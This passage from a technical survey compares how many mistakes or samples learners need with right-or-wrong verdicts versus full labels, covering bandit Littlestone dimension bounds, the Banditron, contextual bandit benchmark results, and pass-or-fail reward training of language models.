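Many classes can be learned with fewer mistakes than their size suggests. The Littlestone dimension L is the exact mistake bound for deterministic learners with full labels. It is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree in which each node has a context, the two branches below it have different labels, and for every path some rule in the class agrees with all the labels along it. The bandit Littlestone dimension is the exact mistake bound for deterministic learners with verdicts. It is defined the same way, except that each node has a branch for each of the K labels, and for every path some rule in the class disagrees with all the labels along it.

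Suppose the office receives six printed forms and each can go to any of ten departments, so there are a million possible rules. The table shows the fewest mistakes a learner can guarantee.

| Learner | Full labels | Verdicts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 6 | 54 | 9 |
| Randomized | 5.4 | 27 | 5 |

With only verdicts as feedback, a deterministic learner may try the right department last every time and so make nine mistakes per form. A learner that tries the departments in random order averages 4.5 mistakes per form, and Daniely and Halbertal prove that no learner can do better.

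### From K ln K to K

In other classes, partial feedback multiplies a deterministic learner's mistakes by more than K − 1. *Multiclass Online Learnability under Bandit Feedback* (Raman, Raman and colleagues, 2023) credits Auer and Long (1999) with proving that the bandit Littlestone dimension is at most of order K·ln K times L. In 2013, Daniely and Halbertal proved an explicit bound of 4·K·ln K·L, which they believed was the first such bound for every class. Their learner divides the class into groups of rules and gives each group a capacity of K^(2ℓ), where ℓ is the group's Littlestone dimension. After each mistake, it splits some groups into simpler ones, which multiplies the total capacity by at most 1 − 1/(2K). The total starts at K^(2L) and can't fall below 1, which gives the bound.

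Philip Long's *New bounds on the price of bandit feedback* lowered the constant to 1, giving a factor of (1 + o(1))·K·ln K, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as K grows. Long also showed that some classes require a factor of this order, and in 2021 Jesse Geneson confirmed that 1 is the best possible constant. For a hundred labels, K·ln K is about 460.

Randomized learners can avoid the logarithm, and sometimes much more. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* gives an example with an archive and K other departments. Up to m forms belong in the archive, and the rest all belong to one unknown department. For instance, K and m could both be 100, with 10,000 different forms.

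- **Full labels:** the learner names the archive until a label reveals the department, then always names that department. It makes at most 101 mistakes.
- **Verdicts, deterministic learner:** the adversary answers "wrong" 10,000 times in a row. The learner must have named some department at most 100 times. The adversary can then declare that this department was the correct one all along, and that the forms for which the learner named it belonged in the archive.
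- **Verdicts, randomized learner:** for each form, the learner names the archive with probability 1/2 and a random department otherwise. When a department turns out to be right, it names that department from then on. It makes at most 400 mistakes on average.

Daniely and Halbertal had asked whether the bandit Littlestone dimension also describes how many mistakes randomized learners must make. The dimension is at least 10,000 in this example, so it can greatly overestimate their mistakes.

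### Running a copy for every possible label

The proof that a factor of order K is enough for every class turns a full-information learner into a bandit learner. It starts with a single copy of a deterministic learner that makes at most L mistakes when it receives the correct labels. A verdict contradicts a copy if it shows that the department the copy predicted was wrong or that a different department was right. The copy has then made a mistake, but its algorithm can't continue without the correct label, which may still be unknown. The bandit learner therefore replaces the copy with K new ones and gives each a different label.

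At each split, one of the K new copies receives the true label. The copy that receives the true label at every split has learned only from correct information, so verdicts contradict it at most L times. No copy needs to split more than L times, so there are at most K^L copies. The bandit learner treats the copies as experts and combines their predictions.

With n experts, the best of whom verdicts contradict at most r times, a randomized learner can limit its expected mistakes to

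K·log_K n + 2Kr.

Setting n = K^L and r = L gives 3KL. The best deterministic learner with full labels makes at most twice as many mistakes as the best randomized one, which is why the factor between randomized learners is 6K.

The logarithm disappears because random guesses are sometimes correct. Suppose r = 0 and the experts divide evenly among the K labels. A wrong guess eliminates only 1/K of them, but a correct guess, which has probability 1/K, eliminates all but 1/K. An adversary can make every guess by a deterministic learner wrong, so the learner makes about K·ln n mistakes before it finds the best expert. Guessing randomly reduces this to at most K·log_K n, which is smaller by a factor of ln K. With a million experts and ten labels, the number of mistakes falls from about 138 to at most 60.

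The learner in the proof chooses its probabilities by calculating how many mistakes an optimal adversary could still force after each possible verdict. This calculation is impractical for large problems. It is an open question whether a simpler method with weights, like Exp4, can achieve the same bound.

### When every rule makes mistakes

In the agnostic case, Daniely and Halbertal also use experts. Each expert follows an optimal full-information learner and assumes in advance in which rounds, at most L of them, that learner will err and what the true labels will be. There are at most (KT)^L such experts, and one of them makes the same predictions as the best rule in the class. Running Exp4 on them gives a regret of at most

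e·√(L·K·T·ln(KT)),

where e is about 2.718. With full labels, the best regret is at least of order √(LT), so the price is at most √K, up to logarithms. For classes that allow every labelling, Daniely and Halbertal prove a lower bound of √(LKT)/20.

If the best rule makes only r mistakes, a learner can do better over long sequences. The 2024 paper gives a mistake bound of order K·(L + r), which doesn't grow with T. Ignoring constants, this is 400 for K = 10, L = 20, r = 20 and a million rounds, compared with about 14,000 for √(LKT).

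The factor of K can even disappear if the adversary must fix the whole sequence in advance. Suppose all letters belong to one department, apart from r exceptions. A learner with verdicts can guess at random for 16·(K + r) rounds, then keep naming the department with the most correct guesses, starting over if naming it leads to more than r mistakes. This learner makes on the order of K + r mistakes on average. A learner with full labels makes on the order of 1 + r, so the ratio is bounded by a constant once r exceeds K. An adversary that can react to guesses can force a learner with verdicts to make on the order of K·r mistakes.

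### The Banditron

Kakade and colleagues wanted an algorithm that a computer could run on large problems. They started from the Perceptron, a method from 1958 that keeps a list of weights w_r for each label r and names the label with the highest score w_r·x. After a mistake, it adds x to the weights of the correct label and subtracts x from those of the label it named. With verdicts, the learner usually doesn't know which weights to increase. The Banditron solves this by exploring at a fixed rate η:

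1. It finds the label ŷ with the highest score.
2. It names ŷ with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws one of the K labels uniformly at random. The total probability of naming label r is P(r).
3. It subtracts x from the weights of ŷ.
4. If the verdict is "right", it adds x/P(r) to the weights of the label r that it named.

With ten labels and η = 0.05, the Banditron guesses each label other than ŷ with probability 0.005. When such a guess is right, it adds 200 times x to that label's weights. When it guesses ŷ and is right, the added and subtracted amounts nearly cancel. Importance weighting makes the average change in every round equal to the Perceptron's.

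Suppose that contexts have length at most 1, and that some set of weights with a total squared length of 1 always scores the correct label higher than any other by a margin of at least γ. The Perceptron then makes at most 2/γ² mistakes. With the best choice of η, the Banditron's mistake bound is of order √(KT)/γ, which grows with T.

Kakade and colleagues asked whether right-or-wrong feedback allows a finite bound on mistakes that doesn't depend on the number of features. Daniely and Halbertal showed that it does, with a bound of 8·K·ln K/γ². Using copies of the Perceptron as experts lowers this to 6K/γ².

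| Learner | Mistake bound | K = 9, γ = 0.1, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, full labels | 2/γ² | 200 |
| Copies of the Perceptron, verdicts | 6K/γ² | 5,400 |
| Banditron, verdicts | 4·√(2KT)/γ | about 170,000 |

If there are at least 1/γ² features, every learner with verdicts can be forced to make about (K − 1)/(2γ²) mistakes, so the optimal number of mistakes is on the order of K/γ². But the method with copies could need 9^200 Perceptrons in this example. No efficient algorithm reached the optimal order until 2026.

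Kakade and colleagues tested the Banditron on three datasets, averaging over ten runs and reporting results for the exploration rate that worked best. The first dataset contained a million artificial documents on nine topics, which a linear rule could separate perfectly. After T documents, the Perceptron's error rate fell like 1/T and the Banditron's roughly like 1/T^0.55. Ten times as many documents reduced the Perceptron's error rate by a factor of 10 and the Banditron's by about 3.5, so the ratio between them kept growing. This growth comes from the algorithm and could be avoided, because a finite mistake bound exists for this kind of data.

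When 5% of the artificial documents had random labels, the final error rates were 10% for the Perceptron and 13% for the Banditron. On about 674,000 Reuters news articles in four categories, the Perceptron's error rate was 5.3% and the Banditron's was 16.3%. The Banditron explored in 5% of rounds on the Reuters data, and a random guess among four labels is wrong three quarters of the time, so exploration directly added at most 3.75 percentage points to its error rate, and most of the 11-point gap came from worse predictions.

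### When the bound may depend on the target

These mistake bounds are uniform, meaning that one number bounds the mistakes for every rule in the class and every sequence. Raman and colleagues prove that uniform learning with verdicts is possible exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite and the number of labels possible for any one context is bounded. With full labels, a finite Littlestone dimension is enough.

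Suppose an office has infinitely many departments, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and every letter belongs to the same one. A learner can identify that department from a single full label. If it gets only right-or-wrong verdicts and tries the departments in order, it makes c − 1 mistakes when the correct one is department c. The number of mistakes is always finite, but it can be arbitrarily large.

Universal learning requires only that the number of mistakes be finite for each sequence. *For Universal Multiclass Online Learning, Bandit Feedback and Full Supervision are Equivalent* (Hanneke, Shaeiri and Wang, 2025) proves that, under this requirement, verdicts and full labels allow exactly the same classes to be learned, however many labels there are. A class is learnable exactly when it has no infinite Littlestone tree, which is a single tree of the earlier kind whose paths never end. If the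 class has no such tree, a deterministic learner with verdicts makes finitely many mistakes on every sequence that agrees with the class. Otherwise, an adversary can force any learner to make mistakes in a constant fraction of rounds, on average. The paper also proves a similar equivalence for the agnostic case.

Having no infinite tree is a weaker condition than having a finite Littlestone dimension. Suppose forms are numbered, and those below an unknown whole number c go to department 1 and the rest to department 2. The class has trees of every finite depth, because a learner may have to search arbitrarily long ranges for c. But once a form numbered 1,000 is known to go to department 2, only finitely many values of c remain, so the tree cannot continue forever along that path.

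The equivalence does not determine how many mistakes a learner makes with each kind of feedback. In the office with infinitely many departments, a learner with full labels makes at most one mistake, while the learner that tries departments in order makes 999 if the correct one is number 1,000.

The equivalence also fails for non-uniform learning, where the guarantee may depend on the correct rule but must hold for every source of contexts. *Non-Uniform Multiclass Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Shaeiri and Wang, 2025) constructs a class that is learnable in this sense with full labels, even against an adversary, but not with right-or-wrong verdicts, even if the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The class with infinitely many departments and one correct answer is learnable in this sense with either kind of feedback.

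Universal learning concerns how fast the error falls for each fixed source of independent examples. In *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning with Bandit Feedback*, Hanneke, Shaeiri and Zhang (2025) show that if some rule is perfect, the best rate with verdicts is either exponential in the number of rounds n, 1/n, or arbitrarily slow, depending on which kinds of infinite tree the class has. For full labels, Kalavasis, Velegkas and Karbasi covered classes with a bounded number of labels in 2022. Hanneke, Moran and Zhang then established the best rates for any countable set of labels, up to logarithmic factors, in *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning*.

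Exponential rates are compatible with a K-fold increase in the data needed, because they apply to a data source that is fixed before n grows. Suppose a learner knows where every letter goes except for one form, which could belong to any of 100 departments. If the form makes up 1% of letters, about 200 copies arrive among 20,000 letters, and the chance of getting too few copies to find the department is less than one in a billion. A uniform guarantee for 20,000 letters also has to cover rarer forms. With verdicts, the hardest case is a form that makes up about 0.25% of letters, with an expected error of about 0.0012. With full labels, the hardest case is a form that makes up 0.005% of letters, and the expected error is about 0.000018, or 67 times lower.

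## Measured gaps on classification datasets

Mistake bounds and sample complexities describe the hardest problems a learner could face. To measure the effect of partial feedback on ordinary data, researchers take a dataset made for supervised learning, hide its labels from a bandit learner, and compare its performance with that of a learner that sees them.

### Hiding the labels

A classification dataset becomes a bandit problem when its K labels are treated as actions. A program shows the learner an example, the learner names a label, and the program reveals only whether that label is correct. If an example has several correct labels, any of them counts. Some datasets assign every label a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner then sees only the cost of the label it named. Because the program has all the labels, it can also train a supervised learner on the same examples and score both learners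 exactly, which isn't possible with a log from a real website.

Converted datasets are easier than many real bandit problems. Most have one correct label per example, and in that case the factor of K can nearly disappear. They are also stationary, meaning the distribution of examples never changes, whereas readers' interests shift from week to week. Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018) call this a key limitation of their study in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*.

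The verdicts are also always accurate, while real visitors sometimes click by accident. *Is Backpropagation Optimal?* (2026) includes an experiment on handwritten digits in which a program flips a fraction of the verdicts during training. Flipping even a small fraction can make the feedback much less reliable. With ten labels and 10% of verdicts flipped, a random guess is correct and marked "right" in 9% of rounds, and wrong but marked "right" in another 9%. Half of all "right" verdicts are then false, whereas if 10% of full labels were wrong, 90% would still be correct.

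### Equal data or equal accuracy

Most experiments compare the errors of a bandit learner and a supervised learner after the same number of examples. This is different from measuring how many times as many examples the bandit learner needs to reach the same error. Suppose that a supervised learner's error after n examples is 10% plus 1/√n, and that a bandit learner always needs ten times as many examples to match it.

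| Examples | Error with labels | Error with verdicts | Gap in percentage points | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.2% | 20.0% | 6.8 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 10.3% | 11.0% | 0.7 | 10 |
| 10,000,000 | 10.03% | 10.10% | 0.07 | 10 |

The gap in error almost disappears even though the bandit learner still needs ten times as much data to reach the same error as the supervised learner. A small gap at equal data is therefore weak evidence that the bandit learner needs little extra data, especially once both learners have stopped improving much.

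The usual score, progressive validation loss, is the average loss of the learner's choices during training, each made before it receives feedback on that example. This further complicates the comparison because the score includes the random guesses a bandit learner makes to explore. It is therefore closer to average regret than to the error of the final policy.

### How much exploration ordinary datasets need

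Bietti and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons and published a journal version in 2021. They used 525 datasets with one correct label per example, five with several correct labels, and three with graded costs. The single-label datasets include medical, text and gene expression data, and 364 have at most 1,000 examples.

All the learners used linear models and updated them after every example. They differed mainly in how they explored:

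- **Greedy** always names the label with the lowest predicted loss.
- **ε-greedy** does the same, but guesses uniformly at random in a small fraction of rounds, usually 2%.
- **Bagging** trains several policies on random resamples of the data and chooses each label in proportion to their votes.
- **Cover** is a practical version of the method in *Taming the Monster*. It trains several policies, rewarding the later ones for choosing labels that the earlier ones neglect. A variant, Cover-NU, drops the uniform guessing.
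- **RegCB** computes a range of plausible losses for each label and names the one whose range reaches lowest.

The researchers tuned the methods on 200 datasets and compared them on 330 others, counting the datasets on which one method was significantly better than another. RegCB did best overall. With the preferred way of coding losses, it beat greedy on only seven more datasets than greedy beat it. Greedy beat ε-greedy on 54 more datasets than it lost. Greedy beat Cover with uniform guessing on 159 datasets and lost to it on ten.

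Greedy learning probably did well because varied contexts led it to try different labels. Uniform guessing also directly adds errors, which matters when a problem is easy. With ten labels, guessing at random in 2% of rounds can add 1.8 percentage points to the error, nearly tripling an error of 1%. On 13 datasets with at least 10,000 examples and a supervised error of at most 10%, greedy's net advantage over ε-greedy was 12.

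Greedy learning still failed on some datasets where Cover-NU succeeded. When the researchers instead chose each method's best settings on each of 530 datasets, Cover-NU beat greedy on 93 more datasets than it lost. Part of that margin is due to Cover-NU having many more settings to choose from.

Of the 525 single-label datasets, 404 have only two labels and only 48 have ten or more, so the collection provides less evidence about the factor of K than its size suggests. With two labels, learning whether a guess was right reveals the correct label, although the general-purpose algorithms in the study don't use this fact.

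### Gaps after the same number of examples

Bietti and colleagues compare their methods with a supervised learner mainly in scatter plots, but their tables give losses for both on two collections of search results. In each round, the learner picks one of several documents for a query and sees how irrelevant that document is, on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average loss during training.

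| Collection | Queries | Most documents per query | Supervised | RegCB | Greedy | ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 31,531 | 10 | 0.789 | 0.790 | 0.791 | 0.806 |
| Yahoo | 36,251 | 6 | 0.588 | 0.588 | 0.589 | 0.594 |

RegCB's loss was within one standard error of the supervised learner's on both collections. One likely reason is that all documents shared a single set of weights, so the number of features mattered more than the number of documents. The table doesn't show how early the supervised learner reached the same loss, so we can't tell from it how much more data RegCB needed.

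Levy and Mansour used the same software and 18 of the smaller datasets in February 2026 to test OPO-CMAB, the algorithm they introduce in *Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual Bandits*. For each new context, the algorithm works out its action probabilities from scratch:

1. It starts with equal probabilities for all K actions.
2. It takes the regression model from an earlier round, predicts each action's loss and subtracts a bonus. The bonus is (β/2)/(1 + S), up to a maximum of 1, where S adds up the probabilities that earlier policies would have given this action in this context, and β sets the amount of exploration.
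3. It multiplies each action's probability by e^(−η·loss), where η is a step size and the loss is the reduced prediction, or zero if that is negative. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every earlier round in order, and draws an action from the final probabilities.

The bonus favours rarely chosen actions, as in Exp4.P. Under the same assumptions, the regret is of the same order as FALCON's, up to logarithmic factors. Replaying past rounds is slow because 1,000 rounds take about 500,000 updates.

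Levy and Mansour compared OPO-CMAB with RegCB, SquareCB and two of SquareCB's relatives, FastCB and AdaCB. For each dataset, they averaged the results over ten random orders of the examples. The table shows by how many percentage points each method's loss exceeded the supervised baseline's on two datasets with two labels each. The researchers identify these datasets by number.

| Method | Dataset 1015 | Dataset 1062 |
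|---|---|---|
| AdaCB | −1.4 | 2.2 |
| FastCB | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| RegCB | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| SquareCB | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| OPO-CMAB | 4.4 | 1.4 |

The differences were larger on other datasets. On dataset 1084, which has three labels, the best method was 0.2 points behind the baseline and the worst was 21.5 points behind. On dataset 835, which has two labels, every method was at least 19 points behind. Over all 18 datasets, SquareCB came closest to the baseline twice and each of the other methods did so four times, so Levy and Mansour conclude that no method was clearly better than the rest.

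Fifteen of these datasets have two labels, so their gaps must come from the algorithms, their exploration or chance. Tuning also favoured the bandit methods, because the researchers tried 360 configurations of AdaCB and only five of the supervised learner on each dataset, then used the best of each on the same data. This may help explain the negative entries, since a learner with less information shouldn't normally do better.

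Gaps tend to be wider when there are more possible labels. Zhang, Jung and Tewari (2019), in *Online Multiclass Boosting with Bandit Feedback*, tested boosting, which combines the votes of many weak prediction rules. They duplicated and shuffled each dataset to make it longer, and measured accuracy on the last fifth of the examples.

| Dataset | K | Examples, with repeats | Accuracy with labels | Accuracy with verdicts |
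|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 3 | 6,250 | 93% | 97% |
| Car | 4 | 10,368 | 96% | 98% |
| Nursery | 4 | 51,840 | 98% | 95% |
| Movement | 5 | 165,631 | 97% | 97% |
| Mice | 8 | 8,640 | 96% | 87% |
| Isolet | 26 | 116,955 | 90% | 66% |

These are the results for the adaptive version of the algorithm. On Isolet, a dataset of spoken letters, the bandit learner replaced its best guess with a random other label in 10% of rounds. Its accuracy was 66%, so its best guesses were right about 73% of the time. Exploration therefore accounts for about 7 points of the 24-point gap, and worse predictions account for the other 17. The learner was still improving when the data ran out, and the results don't show how many more examples it would have needed to reach 90%.

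*ART of PIV* (2026) trains a program to choose a method for estimating how a fluid moves from each pair of images, with the methods as the actions. Three versions, again compared at equal amounts of data, learned from the name of the best method, the errors of all the methods, or only the error of the chosen method (bandit feedback). With the largest sets of methods tested, the version trained on all the errors did best and the bandit version did worst.

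### How many verdicts replace 50,000 labels

Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke (2018) report an experiment in *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback* that allows an estimate of how much more data partial feedback requires. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories with 50,000 training images. The bandit version of the classifier learned from a log of guesses by a simple hand-written policy, which was wrong on about 49% of the training images. For each guess, the log recorded whether it was right and the probability with which the policy had chosen it.

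With importance weighting alone, the classifier did worse than the policy that had produced the log, because a flexible model can lower its estimated loss without learning to classify the images. If a right guess has loss 0 and a wrong one has loss 1, the model can reduce the estimate to almost zero by giving a low probability to every wrong guess in the log. Right guesses add nothing to the estimate, so minimizing it does not favor repeating them. The estimate is unbiased for any policy fixed in advance, but a flexible model trained on the log can fit the particular guesses recorded there.

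Joachims and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a constant λ from every loss. The classifier then minimizes the average of

(loss − λ) · π(a|x)/p(a|x),

where π(a|x) is the classifier's own probability for the logged guess a. With λ = 0.9, a right guess counts as −0.9 and a wrong one as 0.1, so the classifier gains by repeating right guesses. The researchers trained a network for each of nine values of λ. For each network, they divided the importance-weighted total loss by the total of the weights, and kept the network with the lowest result. Values of λ between 0.8 and 1 worked well.

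The classifier's error on new images fell from 13% to 8.2% as the log grew from about 50,000 to about 250,000 examples with bandit feedback. The same network trained on all 50,000 labels had an error of roughly 8.2%, so the gap at equal data was about 5 percentage points. The bandit learner needed at most about five times as many examples to reach the same accuracy, a factor equal to half of K.

The ratio is below K mainly because the logging policy was already right about half the time. Uniform guessing would need about 500,000 guesses, each marked right or wrong, to collect 50,000 correct labels. A policy that is right 51% of the time would need about 98,000, and the images it labels correctly would still be a representative sample if it were equally likely to be right on every image. The measured figure of 250,000 lies between the two. A real system would need earlier data to get such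 a policy, perhaps a small set of labelled examples, and the factor of five does not include that data.

The log also reused the same 50,000 images, so 250,000 verdicts meant about five per image. If the policy had a 51% chance of being right each time, five guesses would reveal the correct label for 97% of the images, compared with 41% for uniform guessing. The experiment therefore shows how many verdicts can replace the labels of a fixed set of images. The ratio could be lower if every verdict used a new image, because 250,000 guesses would then reveal the labels of about 127,500 different images.

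### What the algorithm adds

A measured ratio reflects the algorithm as well as the missing information. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) separates the two on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A policy-gradient learner draws a label from its current probabilities and makes that label more likely if it was right. On average, this weights each image by the learner's current chance of labelling it correctly. An image with a 1% chance counts a fiftieth as much as one with a 50% chance, whereas ordinary supervised training weights them equally. Even unlimited feedback on whether its labels are right would not remove this difference. The paper's method makes the weights more equal and closes roughly half the gap between policy gradient and supervised training.

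On the same task, the method in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reached 5% error after 1,600 steps of 100 images each, compared with 2,200 steps for the earlier method. Both methods were told only whether each guess was right or wrong, so the change of algorithm alone reduced the number of guesses required from 220,000 to 160,000.

An inefficient algorithm can push the ratio above K. The Banditron would eventually do this on separable documents if its error kept falling so much more slowly than the Perceptron's.

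## Language models trained on pass-or-fail rewards

A language model can learn from the same right-or-wrong feedback as an image classifier, but it chooses among far more possible answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common form of training, the model writes code or a solution to a math problem, and a program checks whether the code passes its tests or the final answer is correct. The main alternative, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce correct solutions from people or another model.

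### A whole response as one action

The prompt is the context, the complete response is the action, and the checker's verdict is the reward. Although the model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, treating the whole response as a single action loses nothing, because each token only extends the text in a known way and no reward arrives before the end. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi note this in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025). The simplification fails if the model talks to a user halfway through, because the learner can't predict what the user will say.

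If a language model chooses among k tokens at each of L positions, and each complete response counts as one action, there are K = k^L actions. K is 10^20 for 20-digit answers and 10^5000 for 1,000-token responses with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. If the model needed K times as many pass-or-fail rewards as a supervised learner needs labels, training it this way would be infeasible.

In practice the model doesn't start by guessing at random. It has already learned from a huge amount of text, and may write the correct response with some useful probability α before the first verdict arrives. To see why this matters, consider the simplest training method, policy gradient. After writing response y to prompt x and receiving reward r, the learner changes the model's parameters w by the rule

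w ← w + η · r · ∇ ln p_w(y|x),

where p_w(y|x) is the model's probability of writing y and η is a step size. The gradient points in the direction that makes y more likely. If the response is wrong, r is 0 and nothing changes. If it is right, the learner takes the same step that supervised training would take on a demonstration of y. Policy gradient with these rewards is therefore a form of guess-and-keep. Uniform guessing finds a correct response once in K attempts, and the starting model finds one about once in 1/α attempts.

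Practical variants such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization) draw several responses to each prompt and subtract their average reward from each response's reward, so they also make wrong responses less likely.

### What replaces the number of actions

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, turn this idea into a guarantee for a simplified language model. They make three assumptions:

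1. A fixed list of features φ, of length at most 1, describes each possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The token's probability is proportional to e^(w·φ). Training changes only the weights w, as if it adjusted only the last layer of a neural network.
2. Every prompt has exactly one correct response, and it has L tokens.
3. Some weights of length 1 score the correct next token higher than any other by at least γ, at every position, provided that all the earlier tokens are correct.

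The last assumption extends the margin condition for the Perceptron and the Banditron to sequences. Under these assumptions, about 1/(γ²ε) demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for the model to write the correct response with average probability 1−ε.

With verdicts instead of demonstrations, the learner treats each new prompt as follows:

1. It draws a response from the current model and has it checked.
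2. If the response is wrong, it draws up to about 1/α more, stopping at the first correct one. It takes each of these either from the starting model or from uniform guessing, with equal probability.
3. If it has found a correct response, it takes a gradient step that makes this response more likely.

The number of verdicts needed is of order

(1/α + 1/ε)/γ²,

up to logarithms. The two terms add because the learner seldom needs the extra attempts. A learner that sees the correct response after every mistake makes only about 1/γ² mistakes, however many prompts arrive. Finding the correct response after each of these mistakes takes about 1/α attempts, or 1/(αγ²) in total. The other 1/(γ²ε) verdicts are the first attempts, one for each prompt.

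Dividing by the number of demonstrations gives a ratio of 1 + ε/α. The table uses γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. At these values, supervised training needs about 10,000 demonstrations. Like the formulas, the table omits constants and logarithms.

| Starting model's chance α | Verdicts, several attempts per prompt | Price | Verdicts, one attempt per prompt | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,200 | 1.02 | 20,000 | 2 |
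| 0.01 | 20,000 | 2 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 1,010,000 | 101 | 100,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 10^−20 (random digits, L = 20) | 10^22 | 10^18 | 10^24 | 10^20 |

In the usual contextual bandit problem, the learner gets only one attempt per context, and the requirement becomes 1/(αγ²ε), with 1/α in place of K. Repeated attempts help because the learner can retry a hard prompt without waiting for it to appear again. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that both rates are optimal up to logarithmic factors.

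Without a useful starting model, α is 1/K and the dependence on K returns. For single-token responses, the online version of the method makes on the order of K/γ² mistakes, which is optimal and which the Banditron did not achieve. It also needs little computation per round.

These assumptions hold only loosely in practice. A mathematics problem usually has many acceptable solutions, and training changes the features as well as the last layer. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of recent progress, describes it as an open question when pass-or-fail rewards provide enough information and when richer labels are necessary.

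### Prompts the starting model can't solve

The probability α differs from prompt to prompt. A learner can fail on the hardest fraction ε of prompts and still reach an error of ε, so the relevant α is roughly the lowest probability among the remaining prompts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this value the likelihood quantile.

Suppose the answers have 20 digits, and the starting model has at least a 2% chance of success on 90% of prompts but does no better than random guessing on the other 10%. To reduce the error to just over 10%, the learner can ignore that 10%, so 1/α is at most 50. To reduce the error to 5%, it must solve half of that 10%, so 1/α is 10^20. As with coverage in logged data, the learner gets no evidence about actions that the system practically never takes.

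More supervised training beforehand would raise α, but in the worst case a modest number of demonstrations isn't enough. With fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) demonstrations, the likelihood quantile at ε can be as low as k^(−L), whatever supervised method produced the starting model. With many more than that, the supervised model already has an error of about ε, so the pass-or-fail rewards are unnecessary.

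Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu illustrate the barrier with artificial data. Each response had 128 tokens, each with 32 possible values, and prompts came from 32 clusters. After some supervised training, the model's probability of the correct response was below 10^−12 at the centres of four clusters. They then ran 4,000 steps of policy gradient with 1,024 prompts each. The probability stayed near zero on those four clusters, and the overall error stopped falling. This was expected because only about 512,000 of the 4.1 million training prompts came from those clusters, so at the starting probabilities the chance of even one correct response was less than one in a million.

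Researchers tested Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 500 mathematics problems before and after it was trained for reasoning. The trained version had higher success rates on most of the problems, but both versions had an estimated success rate of zero on the hardest ones. Each estimate used 64 attempts per problem, and a model with a 1% chance of success fails 64 times in a row more than half the time. The true success rates on some of these problems may therefore be slightly above zero, in which case further training could learn from the rare successes.

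A more controlled test deliberately varied the starting model. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models only for producing one particular film quotation. Models first trained to produce the quotation learned quickly. Models trained to avoid it never produced it, so they received no reward and learned nothing. Among unmodified models, one with a 3.5% chance of producing the quotation succeeded after about 40 steps without progress, and a smaller one with a 0.5% chance failed. The comparison between unmodified models is weaker evidence because they also differed in size, and a model with a 0.5% chance should eventually produce the quotation if training continues long enough.

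A poor starting model can increase the computation a learner needs without increasing the number of verdicts. Foster and colleagues consider rewards that are a linear function of d known features of the prompt and response, so the reward for one response is informative about others. An earlier method that gives a bonus to unfamiliar responses, much as Exp4.P does for rarely tried actions, then needs only about d²·ln(1/δ)/ε² verdicts, a number that doesn't depend on the starting model. But finding the responses worth checking still takes computation. Foster and colleagues prove that any learner that can only draw samples from its models needs a number of samples that grows like 1/α, up to a limit set by how far training may move the model from its starting point.

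### Rewarding each step

A checker that gives feedback on every step makes the search much shorter. Suppose the correct response has 20 tokens and the starting model gives each a 50% chance if the earlier ones are right. The model writes the whole response correctly about once in a million attempts (2^20 = 1,048,576). If the checker confirms or rejects each token as the model writes it, the learner needs about two attempts per token, or 40 in all.

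For this kind of feedback, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that the number of verdicts needed is of order

(L·min(1/α₁, k) + 1/ε)/γ²,

up to logarithms. Here α₁ is the starting model's lowest probability for a correct next token, again leaving aside the hardest prompts. Even for a model that guesses at random, the worst case falls from k^L to L·k, which for 20 digits is from 10^20 to 200. In the experiment with 32 clusters, rewards for each step raised the average probability of a correct response on the four hard clusters, and the overall error kept falling.

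Such a checker is not an ordinary bandit reward, and it can be hard to build because the theorem requires it to recognize every correct beginning of a response. Checking a final answer requires only the correct answer. Clay and colleagues used rougher forms of partial credit. For the quotation, they gave higher rewards to responses that needed fewer changes to match the target. For a competition problem, another language model awarded credit for any of five parts of the solution. They conclude that, with detailed and accurate enough partial credit, a model can learn behaviour that it would almost never have produced at the start.

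### Counting bits

Many comparisons of verdicts and demonstrations measure how much information each provides. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If K labels are equally likely, learning which one is correct provides log₂ K bits. The verdict on a guess that has probability p of being right provides, on average,

p·log₂(1/p) + (1−p)·log₂(1/(1−p))

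bits. For K = 1,000, a label provides 9.97 bits, while the verdict on one guess provides 0.0114 bits, because it is almost always "wrong". The ratio is about 874. Later verdicts are more informative, since each wrong guess leaves fewer candidates. Trying the labels one after another takes about 500 guesses on average, which is 0.02 bits per guess.

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* tests the prediction by having a small neural network memorize one number between 1 and N. Each result is the average of ten runs. When given the label, the network took two rounds at every value of N. The table compares this with right-or-wrong feedback.

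| N | Bits in a label | Bits in the first verdict | Ratio of bits | Rounds with verdicts | Measured ratio of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.469 | 7.1 | 19 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.081 | 82 | 129 | 65 |
| 500 | 8.97 | 0.021 | 431 | 599 | 300 |

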